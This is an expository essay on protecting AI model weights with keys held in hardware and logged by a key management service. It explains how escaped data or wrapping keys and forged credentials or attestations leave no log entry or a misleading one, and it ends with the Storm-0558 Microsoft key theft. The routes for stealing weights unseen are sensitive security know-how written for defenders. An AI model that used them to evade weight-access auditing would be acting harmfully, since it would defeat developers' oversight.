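# How encryption keys escape hardware protection, and what that does to the record of model weight decryptions

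## How encrypted model weights depend on keys held in hardware

AI developers can store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as encrypted files and keep the encryption key inside tamper-resistant hardware. A service in front of the hardware checks and logs each request to use the key. Developers can use this log to work out when anyone could have decrypted the model, but only while no usable copy of the key exists outside the hardware. A key with such a copy is an *escaped key*. Keys escape through ordinary routes such as backups, permitted exports and memory that a crashing machine writes to disk.

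### What the key protects

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says the largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion of them. The software developer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the size of the files as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary solid-state drive. If a company instead sells access to a model of that size, a thief who stole a drive containing the weights could run the model without the company's permission or knowledge.

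Developers often run their models on machines owned by others, such as cloud companies or business customers. NVIDIA names theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers. Encryption protects stored files from this theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat well-encrypted weights as unreadable without the key, so a developer can keep them in cloud storage that is less secure than the environment where the model runs.

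Encrypting the stored files does not protect the weights while the model is running, because its multiplications use the unencrypted values. There are methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this scale. Each machine that runs the model therefore has to decrypt the weights first, and whoever controls the key decides which machines can do so.

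### Why the hardware does not decrypt the weights itself

A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and does the cryptographic work itself. A caller sends it data and gets back the encrypted or decrypted result, never the key. Cloud companies usually put a *key management service* (KMS) in front of these devices to check whether a caller has permission for an operation and to log the request. In the KMS of Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, developers manage keys through a public interface while the main keys never leave the service, according to *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), an article by the security consultancy Trail of Bits.

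Model weights are too large to send through the HSM for decryption. AWS's *encrypt* command accepts at most 4,096 bytes per call, and the limit in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* guide is 64 KiB. Files the size of Kimi K3's would take about 380 million calls at the AWS limit, or 24 million at Google's, and every server would have to repeat them each time it loaded the model. The limits are deliberate. Google Cloud designed its KMS to manage keys that encrypt other keys, and Yandex Cloud, which has a 32 KB limit, cites the load on the service and the time data takes to travel there and back.

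Developers use *envelope encryption* instead. One key, the *data key*, encrypts the weight files on an ordinary server. Another key, the *wrapping key*, stays in the HSM and encrypts only the data key. Write $M$ for the weights, $d$ for the data key and $k$ for the wrapping key. The developer then stores

$C = E_d(M)$ and $c = E_k(d)$,

where $C$ is as large as the model and $c$ is tiny. With the 256-bit cipher that Google Cloud recommends, $d$ is 32 bytes long, and the HSM handles nothing bigger than the wrapped form of those 32 bytes. Google's guide also advises storing the wrapped data key near the files it opens, which is safe as long as $k$ is. One wrapping key can protect many data keys.

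### One load of a model, step by step

The machine that runs the model may belong to someone the developer does not trust, so the joint design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and the one by NVIDIA both decrypt the weights inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE). The processor isolates this area so that neither the machine's operator nor its operating system can read its memory. The hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of what code is running in the TEE and in what mode. It identifies the code by "measurements", hashes of the program and the software it runs on.

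This is how Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design normally loads model weights. Some details come from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a reference architecture last updated in June 2026.

1. Cloud storage holds the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. The host machine starts the approved loading program in a TEE and passes it the encrypted files.
2. The program opens an encrypted connection to the KMS. It has no network access of its own, so software on the host relays the traffic.
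3. The program presents an attestation that includes a fresh public key, whose private half stays in the TEE. NVIDIA also requires a random number that the verifier has just issued, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
4. The program sends the KMS the wrapped data key.
5. The KMS checks the attestation against its policy. NVIDIA divides the work: a verifier compares the evidence from processor, GPU and software image with the expected values, and a key broker then confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result. Under NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, any mismatch has to end in refusal.
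6. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back. This is the *key release*.
7. The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* the readable weights exist only in the protected memory of the CPU and GPU.
8. The KMS writes an entry in its log.

A server can also load the weights more simply, without a TEE. It logs in with account credentials, the KMS checks that the account has permission, and the data key arrives in the server's normal memory, where an administrator of that server can read it. AWS supports both methods. It normally returns the data key in plaintext, but if the request includes an attestation, it returns the key encrypted to the TEE's public key. A developer can block the simpler method by policy. In an example policy from AWS, permission to decrypt depends on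 the measurements, so a request without an attestation fails.

It is hard to tell how many developers load models with attestation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as companies that protect proprietary weights with NVIDIA hardware, though this is a sales page. Anthropic described its own work as research when it published the joint paper. Its post announcing the paper, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, lists model weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt the technique.

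### What the log records

A sample entry in AWS's *Decrypt* documentation shows a user called Alice requesting a decryption at 20:45 on 20 May 2025. It gives Alice's account, a network address, the ID of the wrapping key and a request ID. The entry leaves out both the wrapped data key that Alice sent and the decrypted one that AWS returned, which is sensible because anyone who could read decrypted keys in the log could use them. AWS also logs failed requests and gives the reason for each failure.

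The omission matters when one wrapping key protects the data keys of several models, because the key ID alone does not identify which model's key was released. A set of labels that AWS calls the encryption context can identify the model. In the sample entry, the labels are "Engineering" for the department and "Alpha" for the project. A caller who sets a context when encrypting must supply exactly the same one to decrypt. If a developer puts the model's name in the context, the log therefore records which model's key was released each time, and a requester cannot substitute a different name.

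For requests from a TEE, AWS adds the TEE's identity and the measurement of its software image to the log entry. According to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*, these fields appear only if the request included a signed attestation. A successful entry without them therefore means that the KMS returned the data key in plaintext. NVIDIA asks for less detail about the requester, but its *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* has each release, denial or error recorded with the version of the policy in force, so that an auditor can look up which rules applied.

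None of these fields concerns the weights. AWS's *Generate data keys* states that KMS does not "store, manage, or track" data keys, or encrypt or decrypt anything with them. Whether the program decrypts the files once, a hundred times or never after KMS releases the key, the log will contain the same single entry.

The claim that every decryption is logged is therefore an inference. Decrypting $C$ requires $d$. If the only way to obtain $d$ is to have the HSM unwrap $c$, and the KMS logs every unwrapping, then at least one logged unwrapping precedes every decryption. A requester's first log entry gives the earliest time that requester could have decrypted the weights, but the log does not record how many decryptions followed or when they happened.

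The inference also doesn't cover unencrypted copies of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that when training takes place outside a TEE, the finished weights are stored unencrypted in the developer's own storage before anyone encrypts them, and they recommend destroying those copies afterwards. Running a leftover copy requires no decryption, so even an accurate log of key releases would not record it.

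### From knowing the key to having permission

Anyone who knows the key to an ordinary encrypted file can open it, even on a disconnected laptop, and nobody can take that ability away. A KMS replaces "knowing the key" with "having authorization in the KMS API policy", as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put it. The KMS can check authorisation at every request, restrict it to one approved program and withdraw it later. For particularly risky models, their paper suggests keeping the KMS offline until a server needs to load the weights, so that nobody can use it before then. The KMS can also log each use of the wrapping key, because every use has to pass through it.

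The drawback is that someone can grant authorisation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's policy to admit themselves and asks the KMS to decrypt the weights. This would be disastrous for secrecy but much less damaging to the decryption record, because the attacker still has to go through the KMS and the request should appear in the log like any other.

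The new condition applies only to the wrapping key. Once the KMS has released a data key, the recipient has it, and the old condition applies again to the files encrypted under that key. A TEE confines the data key to a program whose code the developer has examined.

### Three conditions

The step from logged releases to logged decryptions is valid if three things are true:

1. No copy of the wrapping key exists outside the hardware.
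2. No lasting copy of a data key exists outside the approved workload.
3. The log is complete.

Anyone with a copy of a wrapping key could decrypt every data key under it without sending a request to the KMS. A developer's confidence that no copy exists depends on where the key came from and where it is stored. AWS states that customers cannot download the symmetric keys in its KMS, but a KMS can also rely on a customer's own HSM or an external key manager, and then the assurance has to come from that equipment. The strictest arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss puts the whole KMS inside the TEE, so that the key is generated there and never leaves. They read a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND as effectively requiring this for models that must withstand well-resourced state attackers. This arrangement is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage,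 so a KMS inside one would have to run without interruption to keep its keys.

Data keys are harder to account for because they leave the HSM by design. The approved program needs one while it decrypts, so the condition rules out only lasting copies elsewhere. But the machine that encrypted the weights also held a copy before the first load. Google Cloud tells developers to generate data keys locally, and in NVIDIA's flow the model provider encrypts the files and uploads the keys to the KMS. AWS can generate the data key in its KMS, but it gives the caller an unencrypted copy to encrypt the weights with. It tells customers to remove that copy from memory as soon as possible, but it doesn't track data keys, so it cannot tell whether they did. Attestation gives better assurance during later loads, provided the KMS refuses TEEs in debug mode, whose memory outsiders can inspect. Even then, the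 assurance depends partly on trusting the cloud company. Trail of Bits thinks AWS probably encrypts the data key for the TEE outside the HSM, which would leave the key briefly unencrypted on AWS's servers.

The log is complete only if every way of unwrapping a key produces an entry and nobody can delete entries or turn off logging. That depends on whoever runs the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a cloud provider has physical and network access to the KMS it hosts and could bypass its policies. A provider that can bypass the policies could presumably bypass the log too. A developer can avoid this problem by running its own KMS, but it then has the same power over the log, which does little to reassure a regulator who distrusts the developer.

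## What a copied key does to the record of decryptions

If a data key or a wrapping key escapes, anyone with a copy can decrypt weights without calling the KMS, so the decryption will not appear even in a complete KMS log.

Two other kinds of key cause a different problem. An identity service uses one to sign credentials, which state who is making a request, and TEE hardware uses the other to sign attestations. Neither key decrypts anything, but a KMS relies on these signed credentials and attestations when it decides whether to release a data key. Someone who copies either key still has to send the KMS a request, and the KMS logs it, but the log entry looks legitimate.

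| Escaped key | What the holder can decrypt | What the holder needs besides the encrypted weights | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data key | One set of weight files | Nothing | No entry |
| Wrapping key | Every set of files whose data key it wraps | The wrapped data keys | No entry |
| Credential-signing key | Anything the impersonated accounts may decrypt | The wrapped data key and a connection to the KMS | A release to a legitimate user |
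| Attestation key | Anything the KMS would release to the imitated program | The wrapped data key, a connection to the KMS and usually valid credentials | A release to an approved TEE |

### A data key

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters at two bytes each, so its files total 2 TB. Someone copies the 32-byte data key from a server's memory and the encrypted files from storage, then takes both to a computer with no network connection. At 5 GB per second, that computer decrypts the files in just under seven minutes. The KMS receives no request during that time, so the log gains no entry. The thief needs a lot of hardware to run a model of this size, but not to copy or sell the decrypted files.

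The assumed speed is somewhat low. In *crypto*, a proposed addition to the Linux kernel, Biggers (2024) measured decryption at 13,293 MB per second on an Intel server processor, using AES-256-GCM, a common cipher with 32-byte keys. At that rate, 2 TB takes about 150 seconds. With a shorter key and a different mode of the same cipher, Biggers (2025) reached 35.2 GB per second on a single thread of a newer AMD processor, which would cut the time to 57 seconds. The thief's drive is more likely than the cipher to limit the speed.

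*Keypad* (Geambasu, John and colleagues, 2011), a file system for laptops, ran into the same problem. It encrypts each file and keeps the keys on a remote server, which logs every request for one. The owner of a stolen laptop can then look up which files the thief opened. Waiting for the server at every read would make the laptop too slow, so the laptop keeps recently used keys in memory, for 100 seconds in the setting the team favoured. In one test, compiling a large program took 75,744 reads and writes, but only 486 of them, about one in 156, led to a logged request.

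Geambasu and colleagues note that a thief who extracts one of those keys from memory can keep it and "bypass audit records" for that file from then on. If the laptop went missing at 8 p.m., they therefore have the owner treat as compromised every file whose key it requested from 100 seconds before 8 p.m. onward. This adds few files to the list, since the laptop held an average of 38 keys at any moment during twelve days of use by one team member.

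This rule works only if the owner knows roughly when the laptop disappeared. Keypad's design explicitly excludes an attacker who secretly reads the machine while its owner is away. Copying a model's data key is much closer to that excluded case. The original key stays in place and the server keeps working, so the developer has no time of loss to count from.

The log is still somewhat useful after a data key escapes. Every server that loaded the model had to request the key, so the log lists the servers from which someone could have copied it. A machine that generated the key locally, before the first load, would be missing from the list.

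### A wrapping key

Someone with a copy of the wrapping key $k$ can do the HSM's part of the work too. Writing $D$ for decryption, the thief computes

$d = D_k(c)$ and then $M = D_d(C)$,

and repeats this for every model whose data key the developer wrapped under $k$. The KMS applies its access policy and its attestation check before it uses the key. Neither is part of the cipher, so neither constrains someone who runs the cipher elsewhere.

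The thief also needs the wrapped data keys, but developers commonly store these beside the files, so whoever copies the storage will probably copy both.

The log normally contains at least the release that an escaped data key was copied from, but it may contain no related entry if a wrapping key escapes. A thief with the wrapping key could decrypt a model that the developer has encrypted but never loaded. The log would correctly show that the KMS had never released that model's key, so an auditor would have no list of suspect servers to start from.

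The copy of $k$ also opens data keys that the developer wraps under $k$ in the future, as well as those in old backups. Even after the developer switches to a new wrapping key, the thief can still open any wrapped keys they have already copied. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the compromise of a KMS key may expose everything encrypted with it, and advise developers not to protect too many copies of a model with the same key. If ten models each have their own wrapping key, one escaped key exposes one model instead of all ten.

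### A credential-signing key

Many online services rely on an identity service that checks a user's password once and issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is. Other services accept the token if its signature is valid. Anyone with the signing key can write such a token for any user the identity service covers, without knowing a password or logging in. In 2023, the group Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key of this kind to read email.

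If a developer's KMS accepts these tokens, the thief can forge one for an employee who has permission to decrypt, attach the wrapped data key and send the request. The KMS finds a valid signature and an authorised user, so it releases the key and logs the release. A forged request in the name of Alice, the user in AWS's sample log entry, would produce an entry with the same fields. The entry would correctly record the time, the wrapping key and the release, but it would falsely name Alice as the requester.

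The record of releases is therefore still complete, but an auditor who relies on it will be wrong about who had the key. The entry may contain hints, such as an unfamiliar network address or a release at an hour when no server was loading the model, but someone has to look for them. A thief can avoid the first hint by sending the request from a compromised machine inside the company, and the second by waiting for a routine deployment.

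A policy that requires attestation blocks this attack, because a token cannot replace a signed statement from a TEE. But a thief who can impersonate any user can impersonate an administrator, remove the attestation requirement and then ask for the key. Changing the policy is much more conspicuous than making a routine request, so the thief is more likely to be discovered.

One successful request is enough, because the thief then has a data key.

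### An attestation key

A KMS that requires attestation accepts the measurements in an attestation document because protected hardware signed them. Someone with the hardware's signing key can forge a document containing the approved program's measurements, which are often not secret, and their own public key. A random number from the verifier doesn't prevent this, because the forger can include it in the new document.

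The KMS then encrypts the data key to that public key, as AWS does for a genuine TEE. This encryption normally keeps the machine's operator from reading the data key, but here the thief holds the matching private key and can decrypt it.

A forged attestation document would leave a more legitimate-looking log entry than a forged credential does. AWS fills the extra log fields for attested requests from the document itself, so the entry would show the approved measurement. An auditor searching for releases without attestation would not find it.

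Researchers have carried out attacks of this kind on Intel hardware. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and used them to pass NVIDIA's attestation with a workload that ran outside any TEE. In the WireTap attack, which *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* dates to September 2025, researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of the Secret Network blockchain, and the network gave them its consensus seed, a shared secret. The attack did not involve model weights, but it followed the same sequence, in which a system accepts an attestation as valid and then gives a secret to an unprotected machine.

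### How much comfort a clean log gives

Suppose that a developer searches the log and finds nothing suspicious. How much less likely is it that someone has stolen the model?

Let $p$ be the probability of theft before anyone looks at the log. Let $q$ be the share of thefts that use an escaped key and leave no entry, which in practice means a data key or a wrapping key. Let $d$ now stand for the chance that the log exposes any other theft. The log then fails to expose a theft with probability $q + (1-q)(1-d)$: all of the first group, plus the part of the second that the search misses. If there are no false alarms, the probability of theft after a clean log is

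$$\frac{p\,(q+(1-q)(1-d))}{p\,(q+(1-q)(1-d)) + 1-p}.$$

The values $p = 0.10$ and $d = 0.9$ are illustrative and do not come from data. This value of $d$ describes a good log, which exposes nine in ten of the thefts it could expose.

| Share of thefts with an escaped key ($q$) | Probability of theft after a clean log |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 10% |

If keys never escape, a clean log lowers the developer's estimate of the probability that the weights were stolen by about nine-tenths. If half of all thefts use an escaped key, a clean log lowers that estimate by less than half. If all thefts use one, a clean log doesn't change it.

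Improving the log doesn't help much once $q$ is large. With $q = 0.5$, a perfect log that exposes all other thefts lowers the figure only from 5.8% to 5.3%. Reducing $q$ to 0.1 without changing the log lowers it to 2.1%. A developer in that position should spend the next hour on keeping keys from escaping.

Forged credentials and attestations affect $d$, because thefts that use them do leave log entries. Suppose that no data key or wrapping key ever escapes, but half of all thefts use forged requests, and reviewers recognise only one in five of those. The average $d$ then falls from 0.9 to 0.55, and the probability of theft after a clean log is 4.8%, over four times the figure in the first row of the table.

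Better logging may also raise $q$, because a thief who knows that the KMS records every request has a reason to look for a copied key. I expect $q$ to be highest among the most capable thieves, who have the best chance of obtaining one.

### The thief still needs the encrypted files

A stolen key is useless without the encrypted files. The key is short enough to write down, but the files total 2 TB and take about 4.4 hours to copy at one gigabit per second, or 27 minutes at ten. Storage services can log who reads a file, and network monitoring may detect a transfer of that size, so a theft that doesn't appear in the release log may leave traces elsewhere.

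The reply works best against an outsider who has the key but no normal access to the encrypted files. It is weaker against someone who already has that access, such as the operator of the host machine. The host handles the encrypted files at every load, so its operator could keep a copy, and the storage service's record would show an ordinary load. In their threat model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker may fully control the host machine and the storage that holds the encrypted weights, and they rely on the key to keep the weights secret.

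A thief can also decrypt weights long after copying them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores encrypted weights until they can be decrypted, for example through a compromise of the KMS. By then the developer may have deleted the storage logs from when the weights were copied.

If a key has escaped, a thief can read the encrypted files even though the log shows no unexplained release. Even a developer who notices that the files were copied could therefore wrongly conclude that the thief cannot read them. Geambasu and colleagues give a similar example of a hospital that loses a laptop with encrypted patient records. The hospital might not tell the patients, even though the person who found the laptop has got around the encryption and read the files.

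Other records are still worth having. If storage and network logs exposed half of the thefts that use an escaped key, the 5.8% in the earlier example would fall to 3.2%. But these logs are evidence only of copying, and cannot show whether or when anyone decrypted the copy, which the release log was supposed to establish.

### Why a tamper-proof log does not help

A developer might try to strengthen the record by making any alteration detectable. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes the usual method, a Merkle tree. Each log entry sits at the bottom of the tree, and each point above holds a hash of the two below it, so the single hash at the top depends on every entry.

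The log's operator can then prove that a particular entry is in the log, and that the current log extends an earlier version with no old entries removed or changed. Both proofs are short even for a very large log, and anyone can check them without trusting the operator.

These proofs cover only submitted entries. Decrypting the weights offline with a copied key adds no entry to the log, so the tree has no gap and every check succeeds.

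Tamper-proof logs do catch unlogged events in one case. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and under *certificate transparency* they accept a certificate only with proof that it is in a suitable log. Someone who steals a certificate issuer's signing key can make a false certificate in secret, but browsers will reject it until it is logged, and the website's owner can then find it in the log. The browser checks for this proof when the certificate is used, on a machine the thief does not control. A thief who decrypts model weights does it on their own computer, where nothing requires proof that the decryption was logged.

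*Transparent decryption*, the other system that Cheval and colleagues analyse, is meant to add such a check. It divides the decryption key among several trustees, which are simple automatic programs that may run at different organisations. Any $m$ of the $n$ trustees might be enough to decrypt. A requester records the request in the log, then sends each trustee the two proofs. The trustee checks them against the last version of the log it saw and does its part of the decryption only if both are valid.

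Cheval and colleagues used an automatic checking tool to prove that, under this arrangement, an honest person who encrypts a secret will find the decryption request in the log if anyone else later learns the secret. This requires that the person can reach the log and that its proofs check out. Otherwise, they should assume that someone has decrypted the secret.

The proof assumes that the trustees behave correctly, which includes never using their shares of the key without checking the log. Someone who has copied $m$ shares can combine them without any trustee's help, so the guarantee no longer holds. Dividing the key makes this harder, since a single leaked share is not enough. But trustees are no better suited than an HSM to decrypting terabytes of weights, so in practice they would decrypt the data key and give it to the requester, who could keep a copy. The log would then reliably record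 the first release of the key but not any later use of it.

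## The Microsoft signing key stolen by Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and says it operates from China. The key signed login tokens, so the group could forge tokens and log in as other people.

The fullest account of the theft is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel with members from federal agencies and private companies. It consulted 20 organisations, including Microsoft, which cooperated with the review. Neither the Board nor Microsoft could establish how Storm-0558 obtained the key.

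### A key past its retirement date

Microsoft has two identity systems, each with its own signing keys. The older one, designed more than 20 years ago, serves consumer accounts. The newer one, now called Entra ID, serves companies and governments. Microsoft automated the replacement, or *rotation*, of the enterprise keys. It meant to do the same for the consumer keys but had not done so by 2023. Engineers replaced those by hand, and infrequently.

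Microsoft issued the stolen key in 2016 for its consumer system. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed this when a project to harden the consumer key systems ran into unexpected trouble. Also in 2021, Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to manual key rotation and stopped rotating consumer keys. No automatic alert told staff how old the active keys were. When Storm-0558 began forging tokens, the key was about seven years old and more than two years past its planned retirement, and Microsoft's services still accepted its signatures.

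In the Board's view, the key would no longer have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys manually, finished automating rotation or set up an alert for old keys. Retiring the key would have helped even if the group already had a copy, because a signing key is useful only while other services trust its signatures. Developers of AI models have no equivalent remedy for a data key, because it can decrypt any surviving copy of the files encrypted with it.

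Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network before. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G technology. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device by then. Microsoft later gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured an authentication token through the device and replayed it to impersonate the engineer. During this intrusion, between April and August 2021, the group searched stored documents for material on identity systems and on how Microsoft manages its Azure cloud.

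Microsoft told the Board that the 2021 and 2023 intrusions were probably connected because it knew of no other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network, but it had no direct evidence. A connection would also fit the group's interest in login keys. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of the secret keys behind RSA's SecurID login codes, and to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Those hackers had tried to find out where companies kept the keys for their login cookies.

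### How a consumer key opened government mail

Microsoft says the group first accessed email on 15 May 2023. The Board heard that the access may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days. By the end of June, the group had entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

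The stolen key was a consumer key and should have given access only to consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also gave access to enterprise mail. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of its consumer and enterprise identity systems in one place, for applications that served both types of customer. An application that received a token then had to check both that one of the published keys had signed it and that the key was valid for that type of account.

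Enterprise mail should have accepted a token only if its signature was valid under an enterprise key, but it also accepted tokens whose signatures were valid under a consumer key.

Microsoft's documentation described both checks, but the software library it gave developers did only the signature check. When Microsoft's mail systems began using the shared list in 2022, their developers assumed the library did both checks and did not add the missing one. The Board concluded that without this mistake, the intrusion would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer.

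If the group took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it could not yet use the key to open enterprise mail in this way. An unrelated change made that possible in the year after the theft. Microsoft does not know when the group noticed, and speculates that it found out by trial and error.

The Board found that Storm-0558 could also have used the key on applications besides email that relied on Microsoft's identity service, whether they accepted consumer accounts on purpose or had a similar flaw. Microsoft was confident, based on its logs, that the group had accessed only email.

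### The alert at the State Department

The State Department's security staff noticed something odd in its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. From three years of experience with unusual mailbox access, the staff had worked out which applications normally opened mailboxes and how, and the rule raised an alert when activity departed from that pattern.

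The alerts could have been harmless, and the rule had produced false alarms before. The staff rated these as moderate, investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

They had detected unusual reading of email, but that did not reveal that a key had been stolen. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had compromised devices or stolen ordinary credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acted on Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, on the theory that the group was stealing tokens from them. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that its own identity system had never issued the tokens, and that they were signed with the 2016 key.

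Microsoft then had a good way to find the other victims. After Microsoft invalidated the key, its identity system no longer signed anything with that key, so any token with the key's signature had to be forged. The Board dates the invalidation to 24 June, two days before the discovery, and does not explain why the invalidation came first. Storm-0558 turned to phishing almost immediately, which persuaded Microsoft that the forged tokens had stopped working.

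Most victims could not have detected the intrusion themselves, because the MailItemsAccessed log came only with a premium licence, which few if any of them had. Microsoft told the Commerce Department of the intrusion on 23 June. It first said that the group had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft switched on fuller logging for the department, but could not supply the earlier mailbox records because it had never collected them.

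So one organisation in 22 discovered the forged logins on its own. In the earlier example of forged requests to a KMS, reviewers recognised one in five, which now looks optimistic. The comparison is rough, because most of the 22 lacked the log, whereas a developer with a KMS would normally have one. But besides the log, the State Department needed staff who knew what normal access looked like, and the Board heard that few organisations examined this log in detail even when they had it.

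### Why copied weights would raise no alert

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to reproduce Storm-0558's attack. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it generated tokens through the web version of Outlook and used them to download mail the way the group had. From this test, CISA concluded that Storm-0558 could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed log entries.

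The group could not avoid the log because the email was on Microsoft's servers. To read a message, the group had to request it from one of those servers, and the server recorded the access even if a perfect forgery changed the name attached to the request.

Someone who has copied an AI developer's encrypted weights and data key can decrypt the weights without contacting a server, so a rule like Big Yellow Taxi would have no unusual access to detect.

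This difference matters most when a thief waits before using the key. If Storm-0558 took the key during the 2021 intrusion, it held it for at least 20 months before the first known forged token, and Microsoft did not notice the theft in that time. The theft was discovered about a month after the group began using the key, because its use left entries in a log that somebody was reading. A thief with a key to model weights could wait just as long and then decrypt them offline, which would leave no log entry for the developer to find.

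### Microsoft's first explanation

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published what it described as the results of a concluded investigation. It gave the following sequence:

1. In April 2021, the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a *crash dump*, a file holding the memory of the failed process.
2. Microsoft's crash dumps are meant to leave out sensitive data. A *race condition*, an error that depends on the exact timing of events, allowed the key to remain in this one.
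3. Microsoft's systems failed to detect the key in the dump.
4. Staff believed that the dump contained no keys. They moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where a scan for credentials also missed the key.
5. Storm-0558 later compromised an engineer's corporate account that had access to the debugging environment.
6. The group took the key from the dump.

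Microsoft presented the first five steps as findings. It described the last as "the most probable mechanism", because it no longer had logs that would show the group copying the file.

This explanation depends on the key's move from the production network to the corporate network. Employees who worked in production needed background checks, separate accounts, secured workstations and hardware tokens, and they could not use email or browse the web there. The corporate network allowed both, which made its accounts easier to steal. A key in the corporate network's debugging environment had therefore lost most of its protection, although the production network was as well guarded as before.

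Each step in the account is an ordinary failure, and Microsoft marked nearly all of the technical ones as corrected. So a reader in September 2023 could reasonably have concluded that Microsoft knew what had gone wrong and had fixed it.

### The correction of March 2024

On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction above the original text, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The second step in the sequence therefore had no evidence, which also removed the support for the later steps, in which the key left production inside that dump.

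Microsoft also withdrew its account of the race condition. The error had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, but not whether the dump contained the key. The original post had said that moving dumps out of production was consistent with standard debugging processes. Microsoft explained that it had meant only that its rules did not prohibit the practice at the time, so it could have happened. The rules now prohibit it.

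Microsoft originally blamed a race condition for the key surviving in a dump that should have excluded it. In the correction, Microsoft said the race condition had not caused this, but offered no other explanation. The original text remains on the page and still lists, among the repairs, a fix for a race condition that allowed the key to be present in dumps.

Microsoft kept a broader "leading hypothesis" that key material left the signing environment because of operational errors, and that the group then reached it in a debugging environment through the compromised engineering account. This hypothesis does not mention a crash dump, and it would fit equally well if an engineer had copied the key into a test system by mistake. The Board reports that Microsoft had come to consider the crash dump theory no more probable than other explanations, but also notes that Microsoft never publicly abandoned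 the theory as a likely cause.

Microsoft realised soon after publishing the September post that it was inaccurate, and acknowledged this to the Board in November 2023. It did not publish a correction until four months later, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge the risk of staying with its cloud.

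### Forty-six hypotheses and no logs

Microsoft's investigators worked through 46 hypotheses about the theft. They included an extreme scenario in which the group had a quantum computer that could break the key's cryptography, and another in which an insider stole the key while Microsoft was creating it. Microsoft assigned a team to each hypothesis and asked the team to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today.

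Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft was still investigating and was searching its network for copies of the key. It had found no breach of the signing system's perimeter and no sign of a malicious insider. By the end of the Board's review, it had produced no evidence that anyone had moved the key improperly, in a crash dump or otherwise. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key.

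These many negative results are weak evidence because Microsoft no longer had the records that would have shown a theft. It attributed the lack of evidence to its log retention policies. When the State Department called in June 2023, 26 months had passed since the April 2021 crash and at least 21 since the end of the engineer's compromise. If somebody copied the key when Microsoft created it, the relevant logs would have been about seven years old. The Board recommended that cloud companies keep such logs for a key's whole active life and at least two years beyond it.

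The Board considered it far more serious to lose a key by unknown means than by known ones, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness. It also noted that nobody had established whether Storm-0558 took other keys or sensitive data.

If an AI developer found a stolen copy of one model's data key and could not explain how it got out, it would also have to doubt the other keys it had handled in the same way. Those keys may have escaped too, and the log of releases cannot show whether they did. Finding the cause would let the developer work out which parts of the log it could still rely on. Microsoft did not find the cause in its own case, even though it had far more investigators than most AI developers could assign to such a search.

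### Was the key ever in an HSM?

People often cite the case as an argument for HSMs. Neither Microsoft nor the Board has said directly whether the key was in an HSM when the group obtained it, but the available evidence suggests that it was not confined to one.

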